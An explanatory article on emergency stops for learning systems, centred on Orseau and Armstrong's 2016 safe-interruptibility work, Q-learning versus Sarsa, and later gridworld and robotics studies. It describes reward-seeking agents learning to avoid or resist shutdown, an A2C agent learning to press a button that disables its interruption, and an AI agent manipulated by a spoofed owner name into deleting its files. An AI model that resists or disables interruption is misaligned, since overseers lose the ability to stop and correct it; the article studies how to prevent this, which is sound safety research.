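# Emergency stops for learning systems in DeepMind's safety work, and their limits

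## What is an emergency stop for a learning system?

An emergency stop, often called a kill switch, is a mechanism that halts a system, or puts it in a safe state, when its behaviour goes outside the limits set for it. In AI, the term covers anything from a button on a robot to withdrawing a chatbot from the market. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, helped to formalise the subject mathematically in 2016. Its researchers asked how people can repeatedly stop a system that learns from experience without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

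The simplest case is the red button on a factory machine. Under the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), a single human action must start the stop. The stop must override the machine's other operations without interfering with protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. It must hold until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The designer must make the stop safe enough that people can press the button without first thinking through its effects. The button supplements guards and other safeguards and may not replace them.

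Stopping a machine that learns from the consequences of its actions may change how it behaves afterwards, whereas a stamping press runs the same way after a stop as before. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, which matters more and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside the time the walk takes, the average reward for a trip outside is now ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay indoors, even on dry days. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but accidentally changed the task. If the robot could disable the stop button, it would have an incentive to do so, because being shut down lowers its reward.

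### The five parts of a stop

ISO divides emergency-stop equipment into input, processing and output. Control engineers use a slightly more detailed scheme, the Simplex architecture, for software that is too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as a monitor that checks for violations of a safety boundary, a decision module, a switch, and a backup controller that keeps the system safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same design to controllers that learn. The learned part remains unverified and keeps control only while the safety conditions hold.

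A stop therefore needs five things: a stated bound, a detector, someone or something that decides, a channel that carries the order, and a safe state to end in. Each can fail separately. Suppose the warehouse robot walks on two legs, and its owner wants it to stop before the weather does damage.

The bound might be "no work outside while it rains". That rule would still let the robot walk into an icy yard on a dry morning and slip. Bounds for software are harder to write. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has handled stopping dangerous technology, describes an assistant that drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step would justify a halt.

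A good bound is no use if the detector misses the breach. A rain sensor under the eaves stays dry in a downpour.

Even when the sensor works, somebody has to act on the warning, and the person on duty in the control room may take it for another false alarm. Perez recounts that in February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing after he fell. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Trained people hesitate too. Airline pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require it.

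The channel can fail to deliver a stop order, for example when the robot walks behind a steel door and loses its radio link. Process plants commonly guard against this by treating a lost signal as an order to stop. The channel can also carry an order from the wrong person. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Orseau and Armstrong allow for this danger by suggesting a digitally signed message as an alternative to a physical button.

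The last part, the safe state, is the one that the picture of a red button hides best. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, cutting the power and locking the joints is usually enough. A two-legged robot balances only while its motors run, and a study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) warns that, even with every joint braked and switched off, such a robot is not necessarily safe, because it may topple onto someone. The group sketches five levels of behaviour for an emergency stop or a loss of power:

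- Level 0: the power to all components goes off at once.
- Level 1: brakes take the energy out of the movement.
- Level 2: the robot curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it.
- Level 3: the robot looks at its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe position.
- Level 4: the robot always works in such a way that a sudden collapse would endanger nobody.

At level 3 the stop depends on perception and planning, which are among the things most likely to have gone wrong. The parts can also work against each other. For example, a rule that cuts the power whenever the radio link drops protects against a broken channel but makes the robot fall over. ISO's dedicated standard for these machines, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026.

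Like a walking robot, a chemical plant can be unsafe to stop abruptly. Perez points out that the plant keeps heat and pressure under control by running, so a sudden halt can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk AI systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Perez finds that the Act leaves open what counts as a safe state, which usually matters far more than the button's design.

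### Pausing, overriding, shutting down, withdrawing

"Stopping" an AI system can mean several different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Pausing a system holds it where it is until it is allowed to continue, while overriding it temporarily replaces its behaviour. For example, an operator might steer a robot back indoors, or an automatic monitor might make it step away from a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong call any temporary override an "interruption" and the behaviour it imposes the "interruption policy", so a pause is an interruption whose policy is to stand still. After a pause or any other override, the system returns to its task and can go on collecting reward.

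A system that is shut down permanently receives no further reward, so a method that makes a learner tolerate brief interruptions will not necessarily make it tolerate permanent shutdown.

Withdrawal ends access to a service but may leave the model itself unchanged. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on July 1, after it had trained a filter to counter a known way around the models' safeguards. Perez notes that the technical means of stopping existed from the start. The parties disagreed about who had the right to use them and on what evidence.

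### How a machine learns from reward

The 2016 work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, called its state, and chooses an action. The action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a numerical score that the designer has assigned to what happens. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and it learns by changing the policy to collect more reward in the long run.

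*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates these terms with a set of test worlds built at DeepMind. Each world is a grid like a chessboard, with at most ten cells on a side. The state is the layout of the grid, including the agent's cell, and the actions are left, right, up and down. In several of these worlds, the agent receives a reward of +50 for reaching a goal cell and −1 for every step, which encourages it to take short routes.

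Even this toy example shows why shutdown is a problem for a reward-seeking learner. Suppose the agent's total reward after shutdown is 0. An agent ten steps from the goal can expect about 50 − 10 = 40 if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid the off switch. An agent that cannot reach the goal can expect only the penalty for each further step, so it would do better by pressing the switch. Leike and colleagues observe that an agent has neither incentive only when its expected future reward is exactly zero.

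Most agents also treat distant rewards as worth less than near ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the agent multiplies a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it follows that policy:

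value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, each averaged over any randomness. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earns 0.6 per step by sorting boxes forever has a value of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The value of a situation also equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the next situation, and many learning algorithms use this shorter form. After each step, the agent adds the reward it got to γ times its estimate of the next situation's value, then moves its old estimate a little towards that total.

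The effect of interruptions on what an agent learns depends on what the agent assumes will come next. On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, interventions included. A learner driver whose instructor sometimes grabs the wheel on a certain road would be learning this way if she judged the road by how well trips go with the instructor stepping in. Off-policy learning estimates the value of the best behaviour, whatever the agent happened to do, so the driver would instead judge the road by how well trips would go if she drove as well as possible and nobody interfered. The standard examples are Sarsa (on-policy) and Q-learning (off-policy), and Orseau and Armstrong's theorems about safe interruption depend on the difference between them.

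### The 2016 paper and the "big red button"

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong trace the worry behind their work to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014). The worry is that a very capable system with a goal might resist shutdown, because it collects no more reward once it is switched off. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that Bostrom led. They presented their paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI in New York in June 2016. Orseau called the work "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research" in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, the university's notice of the collaboration, written by Pickles.

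The researchers had fairly modest examples in mind. The Future of Humanity Institute described a Mars rover in training on Earth. Whenever the rover strays out of bounds, its trainers switch it off, carry it back and restart it. Nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, placed the paper in a larger programme. It called interruptibility one part of corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept or assist correction by the people responsible for it.

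The press described the research differently. TechRadar's *Don't panic* carried the headline "Google is building a 'kill switch' for dangerous AI". ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* reported that researchers had developed a button to stop robots from dominating humanity, and Newsweek wrote of an off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that a working stop button exists, and their mathematics starts just after someone has pressed it. They did not build a button, though the phrase "big red button" comes from their paper and may have started the misunderstanding that they did. The designers take care of all five parts of the stop in advance. The open question in the paper is how a long series of successful stops affects the agent's learning.

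Some reporters did notice this. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* has the usual headline, but the article explains that a machine may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward. In a Business Insider article, which the Forum republished as *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), Orseau said that an agent which expects a reward and can predict its shutdown "will try to resist", and that the new framework lets a supervisor take control while making the agent "believe" that it chose to shut down. "Believe" is a loose word, but it correctly suggests that the method changes how the agent accounts for the interruption rather than changing the switch.

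DeepMind researchers have classified the problem in two ways. In 2017, Leike and colleagues sorted safety problems by comparing the reward the agent sees with a hidden score for what its designers really want. They called cases where the two differ specification problems, and included safe interruptibility among them because an ordinary reward function leaves out the wish that the agent should neither seek nor avoid interruption. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. A later ICLR workshop, *Safe Machine Learning*, adopted this division and described specification as defining a system's purpose, robustness as withstanding disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, uses the same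 three categories.

The workshop's version puts interruptibility under assurance, next to monitoring. This makes sense if one thinks of a stop as equipment for the people in charge, made of detectors, channels and safe states. The 2017 placement fits the robot that learned to stay indoors even though its stop equipment worked every time. The workshop organisers still included that concern in their description of the problem, writing that an agent may learn to avoid a supervisor's interruptions if they lead to less reward.

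## How can a system be interrupted without learning to avoid it?

The warehouse robot stays indoors because the shutdowns in the rain cut the average value of a trip outside from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 it earns by sorting. Staying in would be the right choice if the shutdowns were part of the job, like a shelf that is hard to reach. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to treat them as separate from the job, so on a dry morning it should still value a trip at 1 and go outside.

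Roboticists run into the same behaviour today. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained simulated machines on emergency stops alone, with a penalty of −1 for each stop and a reward of 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. An existing method that only minimises stops produced a lander that stayed away from the ground altogether. The researchers' own method also keeps the lander close to its starting policy, and that lander touched down. In their work the machine has to learn the task from the stops, because nobody has written a reward for landing. Orseau and Armstrong instead assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function. The robot then has nothing to learn about the task from a stop, and anything it does learn from one is a distortion.

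One easy remedy is to discard the record of every interrupted trip, but this works in the warehouse only because a wet trip would also have paid 1 if nobody had intervened. The remaining dry trips average 1, so the robot goes out. Suppose instead that rain ruins the boxes, so that a wet trip pays 0 whether or not anyone stops the robot. Sorting is now the better job, but the record still contains only successful dry trips, so the robot keeps going out in the rain and being shut down.

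*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short LessWrong post, gives an example in which action *a* is worth γ/3 and action *b* is worth γ/2, so the agent should choose *b*. Deleting the interrupted episodes removes *a*'s bad outcomes and doubles its apparent worth to 2γ/3. The agent then switches to *a*, which makes interruptions more frequent. The bias remains even if a few of the bad episodes escape interruption and stay in the record.

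### Interruption as a change of policy

Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating the agent for the reward it loses when interrupted. In 2016, he and Orseau changed neither the rewards nor the records. They described an interruption as something the agent does, whereas in the warehouse story it is something that happens to the agent.

In the warehouse story, the robot's world contains a rule that going out in the rain ends the trip with no reward. The robot can learn that rule just as it learns where the shelves are. The new description has no such rule. In the wet yard, carrying a box earns 1 and standing still earns 0. When someone presses the button, the software temporarily swaps the robot's policy for another one, such as "stand still" or "walk back inside". The 0 then counts against standing still, which is a poor way to earn reward, and not against carrying boxes.

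The new description requires a little more of the robot, which has to walk back inside by itself. A person who carried it in would be acting on its environment.

Orseau and Armstrong build an interruption from three components. The initiation function, I, takes everything that has happened so far as input and returns a number from 0 to 1 indicating whether an interruption should begin. It might return 1 when a camera detects that the robot is on the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with the simplest version, in which I is 1 while someone is pushing the stop button and 0 after they release it.

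The interruption policy, π_INT, is the behaviour that takes over. The last component is θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, which caps the chance that the takeover actually happens. If π is the agent's own policy, called the base policy, the behaviour that an observer sees is a mixture:

combined policy = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Suppose the robot is in the yard and would carry a box if left alone, π_INT is to stand still, and θ is 0.9. When someone presses the button, I = 1, and the robot stands still with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. When nobody is pressing it, I = 0, so the first term is zero and the robot follows π.

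Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the chance that somebody presses it. Both θ and I are therefore part of the agent, and its designers set them.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) apply the 2016 formula to drones whose learned navigation policy sometimes has to give way to a remote pilot or an automatic collision-avoidance system. They add a rule for the probability that control returns to the drone's own policy after a given number of steps. The 2016 version has no such rule because the agent makes a fresh random draw at every step.

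### What "safe" means

With interruptions defined, one can say what it would mean for them to leave no mark on learning. Let the agent run for a long time while people interrupt it. Then stop at some moment t and imagine that nobody will ever interrupt it again. How much would the agent earn from here with the base policy it has learned, and how much would the best possible policy earn from the same position? Write V_t(π) for what the base policy would earn and V_t(π*) for the best. The base policy is safely interruptible if the gap closes:

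V_t(π*) − V_t(π) → 0 as t → ∞

For every initiation function and every interruption policy, there must be a suitable schedule of θ, rising to 1, under which this holds. So the trainers may interrupt whenever they like and impose whatever behaviour they like, and the agent must still end up with the policy it would need if there were no interruptions. The robot that stays at the sorting table fails this test, because without the button it would still earn 0.6 a job when it could earn 1.

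Orseau and Armstrong also define a weaker version, in which only the average of the gap over the agent's whole life has to shrink to zero. An agent that meets this weaker standard can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a smaller and smaller share of its time. Both versions adapt a standard from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

The comparison starts from the agent's own position because some mistakes are permanent. There is little point in comparing a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft with one that never did. But this also means that an agent that has got itself into a hopeless state counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there, as Lattimore and Hutter point out for their own definitions. The robot in the shaft can therefore still count as safely interruptible.

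The word "interruptibility" has since taken on a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as operators being able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. This definition does not address learning, so the warehouse robot could meet it by having a stop button that always works and that it cannot touch, and still learn to stay indoors. Conversely, an agent could be safely interruptible in the 2016 sense but fail the newer definition because its actions cannot be reversed.

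### Why the button must sometimes fail

Some presses of the stop button have to fail, so θ cannot be 1 from the start. A learner of this kind finds the best policy only if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, but the definition allows trainers to interrupt as often as they like. Suppose they press the button every time the robot reaches the top of a loading ramp. If every press works, the robot never goes down the ramp, and its estimate of what lies at the bottom stays at its initial value, even if there are a hundred boxes there.

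People also want to be able to stop the robot, which is why θ has to approach 1 as time goes on. How fast it can rise depends on how often the agent experiments. The agents in the paper mostly take the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) they pick one at random, and ε shrinks as they learn. Imagine the worst case, in which someone presses the button on every visit to a state. To try a particular one of m actions there by experiment, the robot must escape the interruption, which has probability 1 − θ, then choose to experiment, with probability ε, and then happen to pick that action, with probability 1/m. Orseau and Armstrong let both ε and 1 − θ shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n counts the visits to the state. The chance of trying the action on the nth visit is then at least

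(1/m) · (c/√n) · (c′/√n) = c·c′ / (m·n)

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, and from this it follows that the action comes up infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, the chance would fall like 1/n². That sum is finite, so there could come a last time that the robot ever tried the action.

With c′ = 1, this schedule brings θ to 0.9 after a hundred visits to a state and to 0.99 after ten thousand. The researchers also offer a much slower schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, which depends only on the time elapsed. Again with c′ = 1, the button works 86% of the time after a thousand steps, 93% after a million and 95% after a billion.

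A failure rate of one in ten matters less if the operator holds the button down, because the agent makes a new random draw at each step and would ignore the button twice in a row only once in a hundred. During a long pause, however, a robot that is supposed to stand still would act on its own at about one step in ten.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use similar schedules for groups of learning agents. They explain that the schedules are slow because they have to allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that θ could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster rise would preserve the guarantee.

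Designers can also avoid the problem by training the agent without interruptions, freezing its policy and only then connecting the button. The agent is no longer learning, so interruptions can't distort what it learns, and θ can be 1 from the first day. Conrad and colleagues do set θ to 1 for drones in service, but they also interrupt the drones during training, rarely at first and then in more and more of the practice flights. Orseau and Armstrong mention the frozen agent only briefly, because they are concerned with an agent that keeps learning in service while people keep stopping it.

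### A world with two states

Orseau and Armstrong use a world with just two states and two actions to show that a good learning algorithm can fail the test even with extensive exploration.

The agent starts in state s₁, which can be thought of as the warehouse. If it chooses b there, it earns 0.9 and stays. If it chooses a, it earns 1 and moves to s₂, the yard, where a earns 1 again. People interrupt the agent only in s₂, and an interruption forces it to take b, which earns 0 there. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

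Without interruptions, an agent that always chooses a earns 1 at every step:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

Always choosing b from s₁ earns 0.9 at every step, which comes to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best policy is therefore a.

Now let θ be 0.5, so that half of the interruptions succeed. The agent that chooses a still earns 1 on its first step. On its second step, in s₂, it earns 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. Assume generously that it earns 1 at every step after that. The total is

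1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

which is less than 1.8. An agent that wants the most reward it can get in a world with interruptions should choose b and stay in s₁ for good.

The same calculation for any θ gives a value of at most 2 − 0.5θ for a, so b becomes the better choice once θ passes 0.4. When the button is perfectly reliable (θ = 1), the value of a is at most 1.5. This is a problem because θ has to rise to 1, and making the button more reliable gives this agent a stronger reason to avoid it.

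The agent that always chooses b is behaving optimally under these interruptions, since no agent subject to them could get more reward. But if the interruptions ended, it would keep getting 1.8 per step when 2 was available. That gap of 0.2 would never close, so the agent fails even the weaker definition. An operator might not notice the problem, because the agent never enters s₂ and so is never interrupted, and a log with no interruptions is also what a faultless agent would produce.

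A learning algorithm might arrive at the policy that would be best without interruptions, which is safely interruptible more or less by definition, or at the policy that is best when interruptions are included, which in general is not safely interruptible.

### One update, three algorithms

Which of the two an algorithm finds can depend on a single term in its update rule. Both Q-learning and Sarsa keep a table with an estimate, Q, of the value of each action in each state. They differ in the target towards which they move an estimate after each step (r is the reward just earned):

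Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state)

Sarsa: target = r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

In the two-state example, an agent whose estimates are already correct for a world without interruptions values action a at 2 in s₂. It values action b at 1 there, because b earns 0 now and the agent can expect 2 from the next step on, discounted by half. The agent takes a in s₁, earns 1 and arrives in s₂. Someone then presses the button, and the agent has to take b.

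Q-learning computes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. It uses the value of a, the best action available in s₂, so the forced b does not affect the result. The estimate for going to s₂ stays at 2.

Sarsa computes a target of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because it uses b, the action actually taken. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.95. With θ at 0.5, half of the targets are 1.5 and half are 2, so they average 1.75. That is already below the 1.8 that the agent can always get by repeating b in s₁, and the average falls further as the estimates for s₂ fall too, so Sarsa learns to stay in s₁.

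Q-learning still learns from the interruption. On the next update it revises its estimate for b in s₂ toward a target of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and so learns quite accurately that b is a bad action in that state. Deleting the record of the interruption would discard this information. Q-learning instead keeps all of the agent's experience, including the results of bad actions it was forced to take, and uses each result to update the estimate for the action that produced it.

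Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the stronger sense. Their proof assumes a finite number of states that are all reachable from one another, bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and the endless exploration described above. Under those conditions, Q-learning converges to the correct values regardless of which policy chose the actions, including a policy with interruptions. Sarsa also converges, but to the values of the interrupted behaviour, with the consequences shown in the two-state world.

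El Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish Q-learning from Sarsa by what each algorithm stores. In Q-learning, an experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the new state. Given the state and action, the environment determines the reward and new state independently of θ. A Sarsa experience also includes the next action, and θ directly affects whether the agent or the trainer chooses it.

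That suggests the repair. Orseau and Armstrong change one line of Sarsa and call the result Safe-Sarsa:

Safe-Sarsa: target = r + γ × (the Q of an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the next state)

The agent draws this action only for the calculation and need not carry it out. While the trainer is making the robot stand still, the update uses the action the robot would have chosen if left alone. In the example, that action is nearly always a, which gives a target of 2. If the agent still experiments 10% of the time, choosing evenly between the two actions, it draws b one time in twenty and the average target is 1.975. This small shortfall comes from the experimenting, not the interruptions, and disappears as the agent experiments less.

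| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Target when the agent is forced to take b | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available | 2 | Yes |
| Sarsa | The one carried out | 1.5 | No |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 2, except when the draw is an experiment | Yes |

Orseau and Armstrong present all this as a consequence of off-policy learning. That is a fair description of how Q-learning differs from ordinary Sarsa, but it is less helpful for Safe-Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, use a more general framework in which anything, such as a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor, may change an agent's action between choice and execution. They rename Safe-Sarsa "Virtual Sarsa" and ordinary Sarsa "Empirical Sarsa", and regard both as on-policy methods. Virtual Sarsa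 learns the value of the agent's own current policy, as an on-policy method should, but still ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether the interruption appears in the equation the algorithm solves in the long run. The on-policy/off-policy label does not predict this response. Q-learning's equation does not include the interruption, so modifying the agent's actions does not change what it learns in the long run, provided that it still gets to try everything. They found the same split between algorithms in experiments in DeepMind's test world with an off switch.

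Many modern systems adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong said they did not know whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Conrad and colleagues train their drones with one such method, in which an actor proposes actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. During an interruption, the actor keeps proposing actions, but the drone does not carry them out. The researchers set the actor's learning signal to zero for those steps so that its proposals are not credited with the results of the pilot's manoeuvre. Like the change in Safe-Sarsa, this keeps the trainer's actions from being mistaken for the agent's.

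This is only a partial fix, however, because the critic still learns from interrupted flights, and its estimates affect how the actor judges the steps that led up to an interruption. If pilots took over mainly in one corner of the airspace, and the takeovers reduced the reward, a drone trained this way could still learn to avoid that corner. In the training flights, the interruptions begin at random times, so the drone has nothing to avoid.

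### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

Q-learning with a table needs a small, simple world in which no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to show that a far more capable agent could be interrupted without learning to avoid it, because a sceptic could accept everything so far and still object that such an agent would work out what the button does and plan around it. Their example was an agent with unlimited computing power that can learn to behave optimally in an enormous range of worlds.

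AIXI, the obvious candidate, is not safely interruptible because it eventually stops exploring, as Orseau had proved. Marcus Hutter defined AIXI as a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate. It starts with a degree of belief in each one, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. AIXI is optimal only relative to its starting beliefs, and some starting beliefs can lead it to settle permanently on a worse policy. Safe interruptibility requires an agent to find the best policy even if nobody ever presses the button, and AIXI can fail to do this.

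An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows why exploration matters. In one world, an agent can choose "up", which gives a reward of ½ each time, or "down", which gives nothing. A second world is the same, except that after a long enough unbroken run of "down", every further "down" gives a reward of 1. An agent that has given up on long runs of "down" will see the same things in both worlds and never discover which one it is in.

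They use this pair of worlds to prove that no agent whose choices follow mechanically from its history can meet the stronger standard in every deterministic computable environment. A deterministic environment always responds in the same way to the same history. No such agent that a computer could run can meet even the weaker standard, because one can always write a program for a world that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes an action other than the one its code dictates. Lattimore and Hutter did, however, construct an uncomputable agent that meets the weaker standard.

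The agent works from a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. It finds the first one that agrees with everything it has observed and follows the best policy for that environment. A single wrong prediction rules an environment out. From time to time, the agent acts randomly for a while, in case its current choice of environment is wrong in a way it has not yet observed.

Orseau and Armstrong changed the original agent in two ways. They had it stick to a single policy between bouts of exploration, which simplifies the proof, and they made the bouts more frequent. The original agent starts a bout at step t with probability 1/t, which would have required θ to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching only 0.62 after a million steps. Raising the probability to roughly 1/√t means θ can rise as 1 − 1/log t, which reaches 0.93 in the same number of steps.

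The proof has to show that the agent explores enough, but not too much. The second requirement follows from a count of the steps spent exploring. In a million steps there are about a thousand bouts of exploration, each around fourteen steps long near the end, so exploration takes up less than 1.5% of the agent's time, and the share keeps falling.

The other part follows because the agent only moves down its list and can never pass the true environment, which no observation will contradict, so it must eventually stop at some entry. Suppose it stops at a wrong one and keeps losing a noticeable amount of reward as a result. Then some finite sequence of actions would expose the error. Each bout of random exploration has a small but fixed chance of hitting on that sequence, and a further chance, which shrinks only slowly, of completing it without an interruption. The combined chances add up to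 infinity over an endless series of bouts, so the sequence is certain to occur at some point. The agent then strikes off the wrong entry, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped there.

The agent is therefore safely interruptible, in the weaker sense, in every deterministic computable environment. "At some point" may be a very long time away. If there are four actions and the revealing sequence is ten steps long, about one bout of exploration in a million will find it, even without any interruptions. The theorem was meant as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeker is bound to resist being stopped, not as a recipe. It describes an agent that learns as well as any agent can in these environments and has no tendency to resist. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the approach does not cover an agent that foresees its interruption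 before anyone has ever interrupted it.

The restriction to deterministic worlds may not be essential. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that meets the stronger standard with probability 1 in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The agent explores more when it expects to learn more by exploring. An agent like this would be a natural starting point for extending the 2016 result, but the proof would have to be redone to include interruptions.

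Orseau and Armstrong also point out that their approach is wrong for scheduled interruptions. Suppose the robot goes off for maintenance every night at two o'clock. If it acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, it would set out at five to two with a full load and stop in the middle of the yard. The robot should expect the interruption and put its boxes down in time, without trying to prevent it. The researchers suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

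## When does the guarantee hold, and what does it leave out?

The 2016 theorems describe simple learners after an unlimited amount of experience. In 2017, Leike and colleagues used one of DeepMind's gridworlds to test neural networks that had limited experience. The agent's route to its goal in this small warehouse leads through a narrow corridor, where people often have to stop it to keep it from running into other workers.

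One cell of the corridor is an interruption cell. An agent that enters it has a 50% chance of getting stuck there until the episode ends at step 100, losing a point at every step. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the interruption, but the route past the button is longer.

Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. On the direct route, the agent earns 50 − 7 = 43 half of the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28.5. If it takes the detour and presses the button, it earns 50 − 11 = 39 every time, so an agent that only maximizes reward should press it. The hidden score counts reward only in episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, 43 to 39.

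This score only approximates the 2016 definition. An agent that knew in advance which episodes would include a stop could press the button only in those episodes and still score well.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because one algorithm was unstable, so the results show what the agents learn when training goes reasonably well. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly and learns on-policy, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

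### What the learner records

During an interruption, the software replaces the agent's chosen action, "left", with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. Rainbow's result depended on a small code change by Leike and colleagues, which made Rainbow learn from the "up" it carried out rather than the "left" it had chosen.

If the interrupted step were recorded as "left", the agent would learn that going left from this cell often doesn't move it. It would then expect less reward from the corridor, and the detour to the button would be worthwhile. If the step is recorded as "up", the agent learns that going up from this cell doesn't move it, which is true with or without interruptions, so its estimate for "left" doesn't change.

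They also switched off a standard Rainbow feature that adds up the rewards from several real steps before using an estimate for the rest. Those steps can include forced ones, so the feature makes the algorithm partly on-policy.

How the software records the end of an episode also matters, as Pronovost and colleagues found with a lunar lander they trained using an off-policy method. If the software records an emergency stop as the end of the episode, the learner counts everything after the stop as worth 0. Suppose the next situation is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. Without the stop, the learner's target includes 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the future, and with the stop it includes nothing. In one experiment the penalty for a stop was zero, and the lander still learned to put avoiding stops ahead of landing. The researchers' solution is to end the episode but keep the estimated value of the next situation in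 the target. In a task where the learner loses a point at every further step, counting the future as 0 could instead make stops attractive.

An off-policy algorithm is safely interruptible only if the software around it describes each interruption correctly, so a programmer could break the guarantee without changing the learning rule.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem for Q-learning covers a world with finitely many states, where the agent can reach every state from every other. If the warehouse robot drives into a canal and nobody can get it out, it collects no more experience. If earlier interruptions had kept it out of one aisle, its estimate for that aisle will stay wrong.

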